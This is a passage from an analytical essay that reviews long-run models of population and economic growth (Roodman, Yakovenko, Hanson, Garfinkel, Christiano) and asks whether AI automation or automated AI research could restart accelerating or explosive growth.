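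The example's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people keep turning extra output into extra workers, which they stopped doing. Growth can still accelerate if investment in other inputs is productive enough. The fairly steady growth of the richest countries over the last 150 years suggests that so far this investment hasn't been productive enough.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, because inventions take time to spread and the economy needs energy and natural resources. When he adds a stock of resources that production depletes, the simulated economy takes off and then collapses. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could go sharply up or down. He names AI as the most plausible cause of another upward explosion, but this is his judgment about the technology, as the equation does not include AI.

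### One curve or two

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko finds that one curve is not enough for newer population data, and fits a slow curve up to about 1693 and a much faster one afterwards.

Both follow the rule d*N*/d*t* = *N*/*T* + *N*²/*C*. The first term gives ordinary exponential growth, and the second makes the growth rate rise with population. When there are few people, only the first term matters much, and population grows by a factor of about 2.7 every *T* years. For the early period, *T* is given as 2,080 years in the abstract and 2,800 in the main text. The abstract is probably wrong, because the paper's other figures agree only with 2,800. For example, Yakovenko gives *C* as *T* multiplied by 0.39 billion people, and his value of 1,090 billion for *C* implies that *T* is about 2,800 years.

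With *T* at 2,800 years, early growth is about 0.036% a year, close to the 0.04% that Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found for foragers in Wyoming and Colorado. The early curve also accelerates, but so slowly that it would not reach infinity until 3130 and would put today's population at only about 0.8 billion.

The curves cross at about 580 million people. At that size the early curve gives growth of 0.09% a year and the later one gives 0.39%, so the growth rate jumps more than fourfold. Von Foerster's formula shows signs of the same problem, because a curve steep enough to fit the last three centuries starts too low. It gives 580 million people in 1700, close to Kremer's 610 million, but only 95 million in the year 1, compared with Kremer's 170 million.

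Yakovenko's fit is therefore a compromise between the two pictures of history, with gradual acceleration and one step. It places the step at the rise of industry and shows no break at the start of farming. But 1693 is only the date where the two curves meet, and the actual change may have been less sharp. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, then stopped growing for fifty years during the Thirty Years' War and the fall of China's Ming dynasty. It had also fallen after the Black Death. The change around 1700 may have happened partly because disasters on this scale became rarer.

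Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels. His evidence is that carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people between 1700 and 2000. Coal cannot explain the early part of this population growth. England, which burned far more coal than most countries, added about 14 million people between 1740 and 1860. The world added about 480 million between 1750 and 1850, mostly in places that hardly used coal.

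### A peak in 2030

Yakovenko changes the later curve so that population peaks instead of growing to infinity. The peak is 8.23 billion in 2030, and population then falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

This forecast already looks wrong. His data put the population at 8.062 billion in 2023. At the recent growth rate of just under 1% a year, it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025, more than four years before the predicted peak, and it is still rising. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

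The steep fall afterwards comes from the choice of formula, not from evidence about births or deaths. Yakovenko borrowed the formula from physics, where it describes two quantities that approach each other and then turn away, and it makes the decline nearly mirror the rise. He argues that growth had to slow once population was changing substantially within one lifetime. This is a reasonable guess about when the hyperbola would fail, but it is no basis for predicting what would follow.

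Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) reach a similar view of the past in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, using 206 population figures. They plot 1 divided by the growth rate against time, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line falling towards zero. Von Foerster's hyperbolic formula fits well for about 290 years of the industrial era, but over the last six decades the plotted values have moved away from zero as population growth has slowed.

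They put the end of hyperbolic growth in the 1960s, whereas Yakovenko puts it after 2000. Both are right, because they measured different things. The growth rate began to fall first, and the total took another three decades to drop below the hyperbolic curve.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also propose population growth as a model for the growth of AI, and find it reassuring that population did not grow to infinity. The comparison has little support. Population growth slowed because families chose to have fewer children, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

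### Charts of milestones

Other writers fit a curve to a list of great events, which lets them go back much further than records of population or output do. The American historian Henry Adams was an early example, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). In 1904 he inferred a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Steady doubling never reaches infinity by any finite date, so Adams also had to assume that the doublings would speed up.

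Ray Kurzweil's version begins when the first chemical structures formed after the Big Bang and runs through life, brains and technology, with each stage taking less time than the last. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that a faster one always replaces it, so overall progress continues. He expects humans and AI to merge in the mid-2040s.

Much of Kurzweil's data came from Theodore Modis, who interprets it differently. Modis thinks progress follows an S-curve, which rises ever faster at first and then levels off, and that we are now near the middle. The physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of turning points in the history of life and humanity. Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of history, fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and to the one that Modis and Kurzweil used. The curves reached infinity in about 2027 and 2029, respectively,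 which he took to mean that change would soon begin to slow.

Unlike population figures, these lists are skewed by people knowing more about recent events and tending to include more of them. Suppose someone lists important events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them shrink tenfold, and the events appear to converge on the present. A writer in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have seen them converge on 1500 instead. Kurzweil combined lists by several people, but this doesn't help if they all lived at about the same time and shared the same bias.

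The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis is also hard to settle with data. On the usual S-curve, something that has reached 10% of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original rate. With rough data, nobody could tell this from exponential growth. Kurzweil says they disagree only about when growth will level off. Modis's method has had its own failures. In 2005 he projected that internet use would level off at about 72%, though he called the figure notional. It has since reached about 92% in the United States.

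Historians who write "big history", which starts with the Big Bang, often use the word "threshold" for such milestones. David Christian's well-known list has eight, including the first stars, life, farming and the modern world. In big history the word means only that something more complex appeared, so these thresholds don't support the argument for thresholds in AI.

### Do these disputes depend on assumptions about history?

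Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think the debate about whether AI will transform society is less technical than it looks. They argue that people disagree mainly over three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress speeds up, continues steadily or stalls. In their view, science can't prove an answer to any of them.

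They apply this to sceptics as well as believers. Modis assumes a ceiling when he fits an S-curve, just as Kurzweil assumes there isn't one when he fits an exponential. They also suggest that an assumption can persist unnoticed. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on expert surveys instead, but many of those experts may have formed their expectations by reading people like Kurzweil.

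The criticism that these curves rest on untestable assumptions about history is fair to the milestone charts, whose shape depends mostly on the choice of events. It is less fair to the research on population, which states its assumptions precisely enough to test. Von Foerster and colleagues made a dated prediction about world population that proved wrong. Kremer proposed a mechanism whose causal links researchers can check one by one, and one of those links has visibly weakened.

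Kremer's mechanism can help forecasters choose between relying on 150 years of steady growth and 10,000 years of acceleration, a choice Fisher and Severini treat as a matter of outlook. If growth accelerated because better technology led to more people, and better technology no longer has that effect, then the recent period is the better guide for as long as people remain the main source of new ideas.

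## Human history fitted by a sequence of growth modes

A single accelerating curve underestimates output growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it in recent decades. The main alternative divides history into a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, so that growth speeds up only in the transitions between them. The best-known attempt to fit such a model to data is *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two-week doubling time that Bostrom quotes comes from this paper.

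### A sum of exponentials

Hanson took the figures in DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) and converted them into the number of people who could live at subsistence level on the world's output. For dates before 10,000 BC, DeLong had relied on speculative population figures from a single 1960 article, which Hanson replaced with newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points.

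He then treated world product as the sum of several growth modes, each growing at its own constant rate. Such a sum can turn sharply upward even though no mode's growth rate ever increases. In the example below, the old mode doubles every 900 years and the new one every 15 years.

| Years elapsed | Output of old mode | Output of new mode | Yearly growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.08% |
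| 100 | 108 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 117 | 103 | 2.2% |
| 250 | 121 | 1,040 | 4.2% |

Hanson's fit with four growth modes had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era. Hanson thought the fit included it only because a simple sum of modes makes the industrial transition too abrupt.

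### Letting the eras blend

To fix this, Hanson combined the modes with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other. If *x* and *y* are the outputs of two modes, the total is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is the ordinary sum. In general, the total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. If *a* is large, a mode that pulls slightly ahead soon gets nearly all the weight, and the transition is quick. If *a* is close to zero, the weights shift slowly even when one mode far outgrows the other.

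The blended version needs only three modes and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. The figures below are from the May 2000 version.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Became largest | Doubling time, blended | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
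| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the move to farming, which he explained by hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labour. For the move to industry he estimated 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farming. With these values, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, and industry's does so in about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234.

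In the blended version, the Industrial Revolution is about half over. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson inferred that rate from how growth was speeding up, and his best-known forecast depends on it.

In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson wrote that the farming and industrial transitions should be about equally smooth, and he counted archaeological evidence of gradual change in prehistory as support. In his own fit, however, the farming transition lasts fewer than three doublings of the new mode, while the industrial one lasts 68. The archaeology may support growth modes in general, but it does not support the abrupt start to farming in his fit.

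### The two-week forecast

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. In the blended version, the move from hunting to farming halved the doubling time 7.9 times, and the move to industry halved it 7.2 times. He added a third case, the growth of animal brains over the last 550 million years. The largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years, so the move from brain growth to hunting was 7.3 halvings. Applying these three figures to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks respectively.

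Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate" and said he preferred the blended version. But the simple sum gives very different results when fitted to the same data.

| Past transition used as the guide (simple sum) | Halvings | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 8.1 | 0.05 years (about 3 weeks) |
| Brain growth to hunting | 7.2 | 0.1 years |
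| Farming to the unnamed mode | 3.9 | 1 year |
| Unnamed mode to industry | 1.9 | 4 years |

An economy that doubles every four years grows 19% a year, below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. If it doubled every 0.05 years, it would grow a millionfold in a year. The two versions fit the past about equally well, so the data provide little reason to prefer the narrow forecast to the wide one.

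Hanson's wording changed between 1998 and 2000. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* put the next doubling time at between one month and four years and expected the transition within about fifty years. The May 2000 paper concluded that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The October revision changed this to "could see" but gave a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". Its abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

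He also worked out how such a transition might look to people living through it. In his example, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which nobody would notice among ordinary booms and recessions. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Steady growth up to the present is therefore evidence neither for nor against such a transition.

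Hanson suggested looking for the next growth mode in a small activity that already grows at that mode's rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. In 2000 his candidate was computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years. He conceded that most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so this sign would give forecasters many false alarms.

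### When the next mode would arrive

For the date, Hanson assumed that the industrial era would bring about as much growth as an earlier era had.

| Version and rule | Using earlier economic modes | Using brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, same growth in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Blended, same growth in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Blended, same growth in the mode's own output while it is the largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

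Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published. In the blended version, industry had already multiplied world product by more than hunting or farming had, though by his definition it did not become the largest mode until 2020.

### Checking the model against later growth

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. World product grew 37-fold, and the simple sum predicted 35-fold. The blended version, which he preferred for forecasting, predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. The test was easier than a true forecast, since he had chosen the form of the model and the number of modes after seeing the twentieth century.

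Part of the 37-fold rise comes from an assumption in the data. DeLong reasoned that about three quarters of today's spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" added a fourfold increase in output since then to account for them. Without this adjustment, output grew about 19-fold in the twentieth century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the unadjusted figures. The adjustment adds a steady 0.7% a year, which makes growth look more regular and easier to predict than it was.

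The years since 2000 are a fairer test, because Hanson could not have known about them. In the table, the actual growth figures come from Roodman, and the others are derived from Hanson's parameters and DeLong's adjustment.

| 2000 to 2019 | Growth in world product | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 2.4-fold | 4.6% |
| Blended version | 2.7-fold | 5.4% |
| Actual | 2.0-fold | 3.7% |
| Actual, with DeLong's adjustment continued | 2.3-fold | 4.4% |

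The last row is the right comparison, since Hanson fitted the adjusted series. The simple sum comes close. The blended version is again further off, and it also gets the direction wrong, since its growth keeps rising as industry gains weight, from about 4% a year in 1965 to almost 6% in 2026. According to a passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, actual growth fell from around 6% in 1965 to around 3.5%, while the economy doubled three times. DeLong's adjustment probably accounts for part of the fall. The passage's writer suspects that the highest growth rates may already be behind us.

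The two-week forecast starts from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. If the true figure is nearer 15 or 20 years, the same 7 to 8 halvings would give a new doubling time of about three to eight weeks, which is still extraordinarily short. The forecast depends far more on the size of the past jumps than on the current growth rate.

### What two or three transitions can support

Suppose the number of halvings in each transition is a random draw from the same bell curve. With *n* past draws that have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the next one should fall within

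*m* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

The factor *t* allows for how poorly a few draws estimate the true spread. At the 95% level, it is 12.7 for two draws, 4.3 for three and 3.2 for four.

| Transitions used | Likely halvings at the next one | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Blended: the two economic transitions | −0.2 to 15.3 | 7 years to 1.4 hours |
| Blended: the same two, plus brain growth | 5.6 to 9.3 | 7 weeks to 3.5 days |
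| Simple sum: all four | −5 to 15.5 | 480 years to 3 hours |

Based on the two economic transitions alone, the forecast for the next mode ranges from slightly slower growth than the industrial mode to an economy that doubles many times a day. The two past values are close together, but two values drawn from a wide range often are. Adding brain growth as a third value makes the forecast look precise, but the size of the largest animal brain isn't an economic quantity, and Hanson noted that it doesn't translate directly into world product. Choosing body size or the number of species instead would give a different third value.

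The date is just as uncertain. By Hanson's count, hunting, farming and industry have together lasted about 27 doublings of world product, including roughly one since 2000, with two transitions between them. If every doubling is equally likely to start a new mode, the chance is 7% per doubling. At recent growth rates a century contains about five doublings, so the chance of a new mode within a century is about 31%. But two transitions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the usual 95% range for the chance within a century is 4% to 74%.

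Even this range assumes that doublings are the right unit. If we count years instead, two transitions in two million years imply a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Hanson counts growth instead of years because a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size or density, or because people in a larger economy make more attempts to find one. A minimum size would be the kind of threshold that matters for AI. But Hanson does not say what the minimum was for farming or industry, so nobody can check whether the world economy is near the next one.

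### Where the ancient figures come from

The number and size of the transitions depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer. He estimated early incomes from population growth, because between 1820 and the Second World War each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. For early periods, both components of his world product, population and income per person, are therefore based on population estimates. In *WEEK 2* (2026), a page for his graduate course, DeLong calls his long-run figures "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

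Kremer relied mainly on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how they arrived at their numbers. The atlas gives a population for Burma in 400 BC, although the earliest record it mentions is a count of houses in 1783. It assigns 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones sometimes seem to have decided how many people a type of economy could support and used that as the population.

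Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones defended their estimate of world population in the year 1 partly on the grounds that it fit the exponential curve "that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Hanson found that growth in the farming era was roughly exponential, but his source, McEvedy and Jones, had partly assumed this.

The figures for some places have a firmer basis, since ancient China and Rome took censuses, as Roodman mentions. But the datasets are not independent. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared the main ones and found that most adjust earlier estimates, often those of McEvedy and Jones. Newberry thinks the HYDE database is the best available. It shows almost no growth before 10,000 BC, about 0.1% a year until 1750 and about 1% since. This pattern resembles Hanson's three eras, but most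 of HYDE's early figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. In 1998 DeLong noticed that the published estimates were close together and warned that this did not make them correct.

The population estimates are weakest for the hunting era. McEvedy and Jones based theirs partly on how densely gorillas live today. Hanson replaced them with figures that draw on genetic evidence, which measures the number of people needed to explain today's genetic diversity. That number can shrink while the total population grows, for example when one group wipes out another.

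Hanson's doubling time for hunting depends almost entirely on two population estimates, ten thousand people two million years ago and four million in 10,000 BC. That growth is about 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. If the ten thousand lived 300,000 years ago instead, when *Homo sapiens* appeared, the population doubled about every 34,000 years. The move to farming then halved the doubling time about 5 times instead of 8, and the forecast doubling time for the next growth mode, based on that move, rises from 1.3 weeks to about 9.

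### Garfinkel's case for a single step

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel asked whether the record before industry shows any acceleration in growth. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. These figures cover most of the farming era, so they largely determine whether the data show growth speeding up before 1700.

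He then took the figures at face value and fitted the rule that population grows at a rate of *aP*^*b*, where *P* is population. As with *B* in Roodman's equation, growth accelerates only if *b* is above 0. Starting from 10,000 BC and adding later data step by step, he found no statistically significant sign that *b* was above 0 until about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, acceleration appeared earlier, but mostly because of one data point covering 10,000 to 5000 BC.

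Including the industrial era does not show whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped once. If population had been constant until 1700 and then grown by 2% a year, the same method would also find a *b* above 0, although the growth rate rose only once. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as steady acceleration.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because with data up to 1700 his estimate of *b* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which fits both constant growth and fairly strong acceleration. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is just outside that range. Garfinkel gives the regressions little weight and describes the situation as one of ignorance.

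He leans towards a single transition for other reasons. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China had perhaps thirty times as many people, which is odd if population drives invention. Some countries today also grow far more slowly than others of similar size. South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, so removing a barrier can raise growth abruptly. Before 1800, every country may have faced such barriers.

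If Garfinkel is right, this is a bigger problem for Hanson's model than for Kremer's, because Hanson needs at least two jumps to estimate how large jumps tend to be. A single jump has no spread, so the formula above gives no range.

### Christiano on simplicity

Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the population figures for the first fifteen centuries AD were mostly unreliable, and showed that a twofold error about the Roman era is enough to hide the acceleration in growth. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The usual estimate is about forty, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled by 1500, the same rate implies roughly a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is within the possible error.

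Christiano thinks that without this evidence, we should favour continuous acceleration. A series of three exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits poorly after 1500, the period with the best data, when growth rose over several centuries. He suspects people take it seriously only because of the traditional story of two revolutions, which rests on the same guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

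The number of parameters matters, but it can't explain Hanson's result alone. Both versions of his model have eight parameters, while a simple hyperbola has three, and five extra parameters would not normally cut the average error from 10% to 1.8% if the 54 data points were independent. Roodman makes the more damaging objection that Hanson never specified how the errors should behave, which makes a good fit hard to interpret. Hanson's errors came in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points are not independent and the 54 contain much less information than they appear to. Hanson also did not test his model against anything like Roodman's, which Christiano was defending and in which chance events have lasting effects.

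Garfinkel answered that economies before and after industrialization differed in so many ways, including their energy sources, education and use of research, that one rule for all of them would be surprising. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a jump harder to explain. If the differences arose at separate times, growth would have risen gradually, and if they arose together, the shared timing needs an explanation. Garfinkel has the impression that they did arise within the same few centuries. He says this seems to be the common belief, but he finds the usual explanations for it unsatisfying. Better population figures for the ancient world would only partly resolve their remaining disagreement.

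Christiano did suggest that growth may look sudden when a small group or sector grows much faster than everything else but goes unnoticed until it makes up a large share of the total. In his AI example, an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two adds about 5 percentage points to growth by the time it reaches a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. Hanson's simple sum uses the same mechanism, which doesn't require a threshold.

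### Growth in steps can also lead to a singularity

Roodman told Garfinkel that he was open to the idea that growth had come in episodes, but doubted that this made an explosion less likely. Hanson projected only the next mode. If the pattern continues, with each mode about 150 times faster than the last and lasting about eight doublings, the mode with a two-week doubling time ends after about four months. The one after it lasts less than a day, and the next a few minutes. Together these and all later modes last barely more than four months, so output reaches infinity on a definite date, as it does on a hyperbola.

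Physical limits would stop this long before infinity, as Hanson says of his own forecast. The calculation still shows that fitting history with steps instead of a smooth curve doesn't rule out explosive growth. But it assumes that the series of modes continues, and at most two transitions support that assumption.

Roodman also finds Hanson's model hard to believe as an account of causes. Taken literally, the model implies that every later mode already existed two million years ago but was too small to see. In the simple sum, industry would have produced about $50 million of output in 1700, or 0.05% of the world total, which is not absurd, but less than a ten-thousandth of a cent in the year 1000. A more realistic model would include the conditions for a new mode to begin, but Roodman knew of no simple theory that specifies them.

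In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers what would change for AI forecasts if Garfinkel were right. His best guess is still that the past fits accelerating growth reasonably well. If it doesn't, he would replace Roodman's projection with something like Hanson's, which also implies a good chance of explosive growth this century. He admits there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. His main argument comes from economic theory about what happens when machines can do research, and he uses history only as additional support.

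Karnofsky also uses history to answer people who say that explosive growth would break a long pattern of constant growth and so needs exceptional evidence. Either account of the past supports his reply, because growth is far from constant in both. Even the single step that Garfinkel accepts would be enough. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps would make at least one more jump more likely than not, but he sets no deadline. Karnofsky's argument requires a jump this century, and the two transitions are compatible with almost any answer to whether one will come by then.

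## Economic models of whether AI could restart acceleration

Some economists look at what made growth accelerate in the past and ask whether AI could do the same, because two past transitions can't show whether a third is coming. In Kremer's theory, better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. That loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson argues that AI could restore it. Higher output no longer leads to more people, but it can pay for more chips and data centres. If AI systems could do human work, including research, higher output could again lead to more workers and more ideas.

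### What changes when machines can replace workers

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of capital *K* (machines and buildings) and one unit of labour *L*. In each period, it adds half its output to its capital and its technology *A* improves by 10%, while labour stays constant.

If production requires both workers and machines, output might be *Y* = 2*A* / (1/*K* + 1/*L*). If a machine can do anything a worker can, it might be *Y* = *A*(*K* + *L*)/2. Both formulas give an output of 1 when *A*, *K* and *L* all equal 1.

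| Period | Growth if machines need workers | Growth if machines replace workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 21% | 43% |
| 4 | 17% | 47% |
| 5 | 15% | 50% |

In the first economy, each extra machine adds less output than the one before because there are too few people to run them, so growth falls towards 10%, the rate at which technology improves. In the second, machines help to build more machines, and better technology lets each machine build more. Growth therefore keeps rising even though technology improves no faster than before.

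*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models of this kind and finds that replacing labour in production is enough to speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Replacing only researchers may speed it up much less. With a common estimate of how productive research is, long-run growth in output per person would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if population grew by 1% a year.

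Growth could still accelerate sharply for a time. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

### Forecasts of explosive growth

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century (world product growing by more than 30% a year) at over 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then leads to such growth. Progress in AI since 2021 is a good reason to raise the first number, but it matters much less for the second. Raising the first to 80% and leaving the second at a third would give about 27%. Economists in a survey Davidson cites were far more sceptical.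 All of them thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year to 2100, though nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

A higher estimate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, who put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. One of their arguments needs no improvement in technology at all. They calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

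cost of one AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. From an estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of chips, they put the cost at $15,000. An economy would then need to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country.

The result is very sensitive to the cost of each AI worker. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible, the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Adding a $100,000 robot to each AI worker, about the price of a welding robot, would raise the required investment above 80% of output. The calculation should become more favourable as chips get cheaper, but it is much more convincing for desk work than for building houses.

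Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated four futures. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2% a year. In two others, machines can do everything after 20 years or after 5, and growth settles at 18%. That figure comes from a short formula:

growth = (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18%

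Here *A* is what a machine produces in a year as a share of its own cost, *ρ* measures people's impatience, *δ* is the share of machines that wear out, and *η* measures how reluctant people are to put off spending. If a machine produced 30% of its cost each year instead of 50%, growth would be 8%. So even complete automation need not bring explosive growth by Davidson's definition, and the exact figure tells us little beyond the assumptions behind it. (In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse and later recover.)

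Their model does contain a threshold in the strict sense. Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each task that machines can do than labour for each task that they can't. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so labour stops being scarce once machines can do about 82% of tasks. Beyond that point some people have to compete with machines for the same work, and wages fall to what a machine would earn. But the threshold rises as capital grows. If capital doubled first, the threshold would be about 90%, so an economy that invests quickly enough can keep it above the share of tasks that machines can do.

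### A feedback loop within AI research

In these models, acceleration depends on factories, chips and power stations, which take time to build. AI research might speed up without new ones, because better software gets more out of existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, once AI does all of this research, the feedback from better AI to faster research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

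Whether AI could restart acceleration depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the number is above one, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If it is below one, progress dies away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of recent efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold. The lowest estimate for the most advanced models is 2.5-fold. If research effort has been tripling each year, roughly in line with the growth of staff and chips, gains of 2.5-fold to tenfold imply a number between about 0.8 and 2.1. Progress could therefore either accelerate or die away, and AI companies publish too little about their research spending for anyone to be confident which.

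*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates a chance of about 60% that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities rest on informed guesses about the returns to research, how much automation speeds up research at first, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

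Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research could sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, made that research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched, and is rising.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, so each round of improvement leads to about 0.6 of another. At this level, the feedback eventually multiplies the original rate of progress by 2.5. If the number reached 1, progress would keep accelerating without further growth in chips or staff, as in a self-sustaining chain reaction. This is a real threshold, and researchers can estimate how far away it is before AI reaches it, which nobody could do for the proposed thresholds in human evolution or the Industrial Revolution.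 The estimate is rough, though, and a modest error in either percentage would change it a lot.

Crossing the threshold might not lead to unlimited progress, or to much economic growth. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at the work that makes up most of the economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but argues that the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and the limits imposed by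 tasks that are hard to automate.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Many people take this as a reason to doubt that AI research could cause explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu write output as *Y* = *AK*^*β*, where *A* is technology, *K* includes AI workers, and *β* measures how much output rises as *K* grows. Using Bloom's estimate, they assume *A* rises by about 0.32% in the long run for each 1% increase in research effort. Growth then accelerates if *β* + 0.32 is greater than 1, so *β* must be above 0.68.

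To see why, suppose capital and research effort both increase tenfold, which roughly doubles technology. If machines can do all the work, *β* is about 1 and output rises 21-fold, more than enough to pay for another tenfold increase. If labour is fixed and capital gets its traditional weight of about a third, output rises only 4.5-fold, which is too little to sustain the process. Whether machines can replace people matters most, since Bloom's figure is the same in both cases.

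The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such results depend on one parameter. In the simplest models of this type, growth eventually fades if *β* is slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity if *β* is slightly above 1. Economists have criticized this sensitivity for decades. It is less of a problem for Erdil and Besiroglu's result, which holds for any *β* above 0.68. Natural resources earn under 5% of income, so a *β* of about 0.95 is plausible in a fully automated economy.

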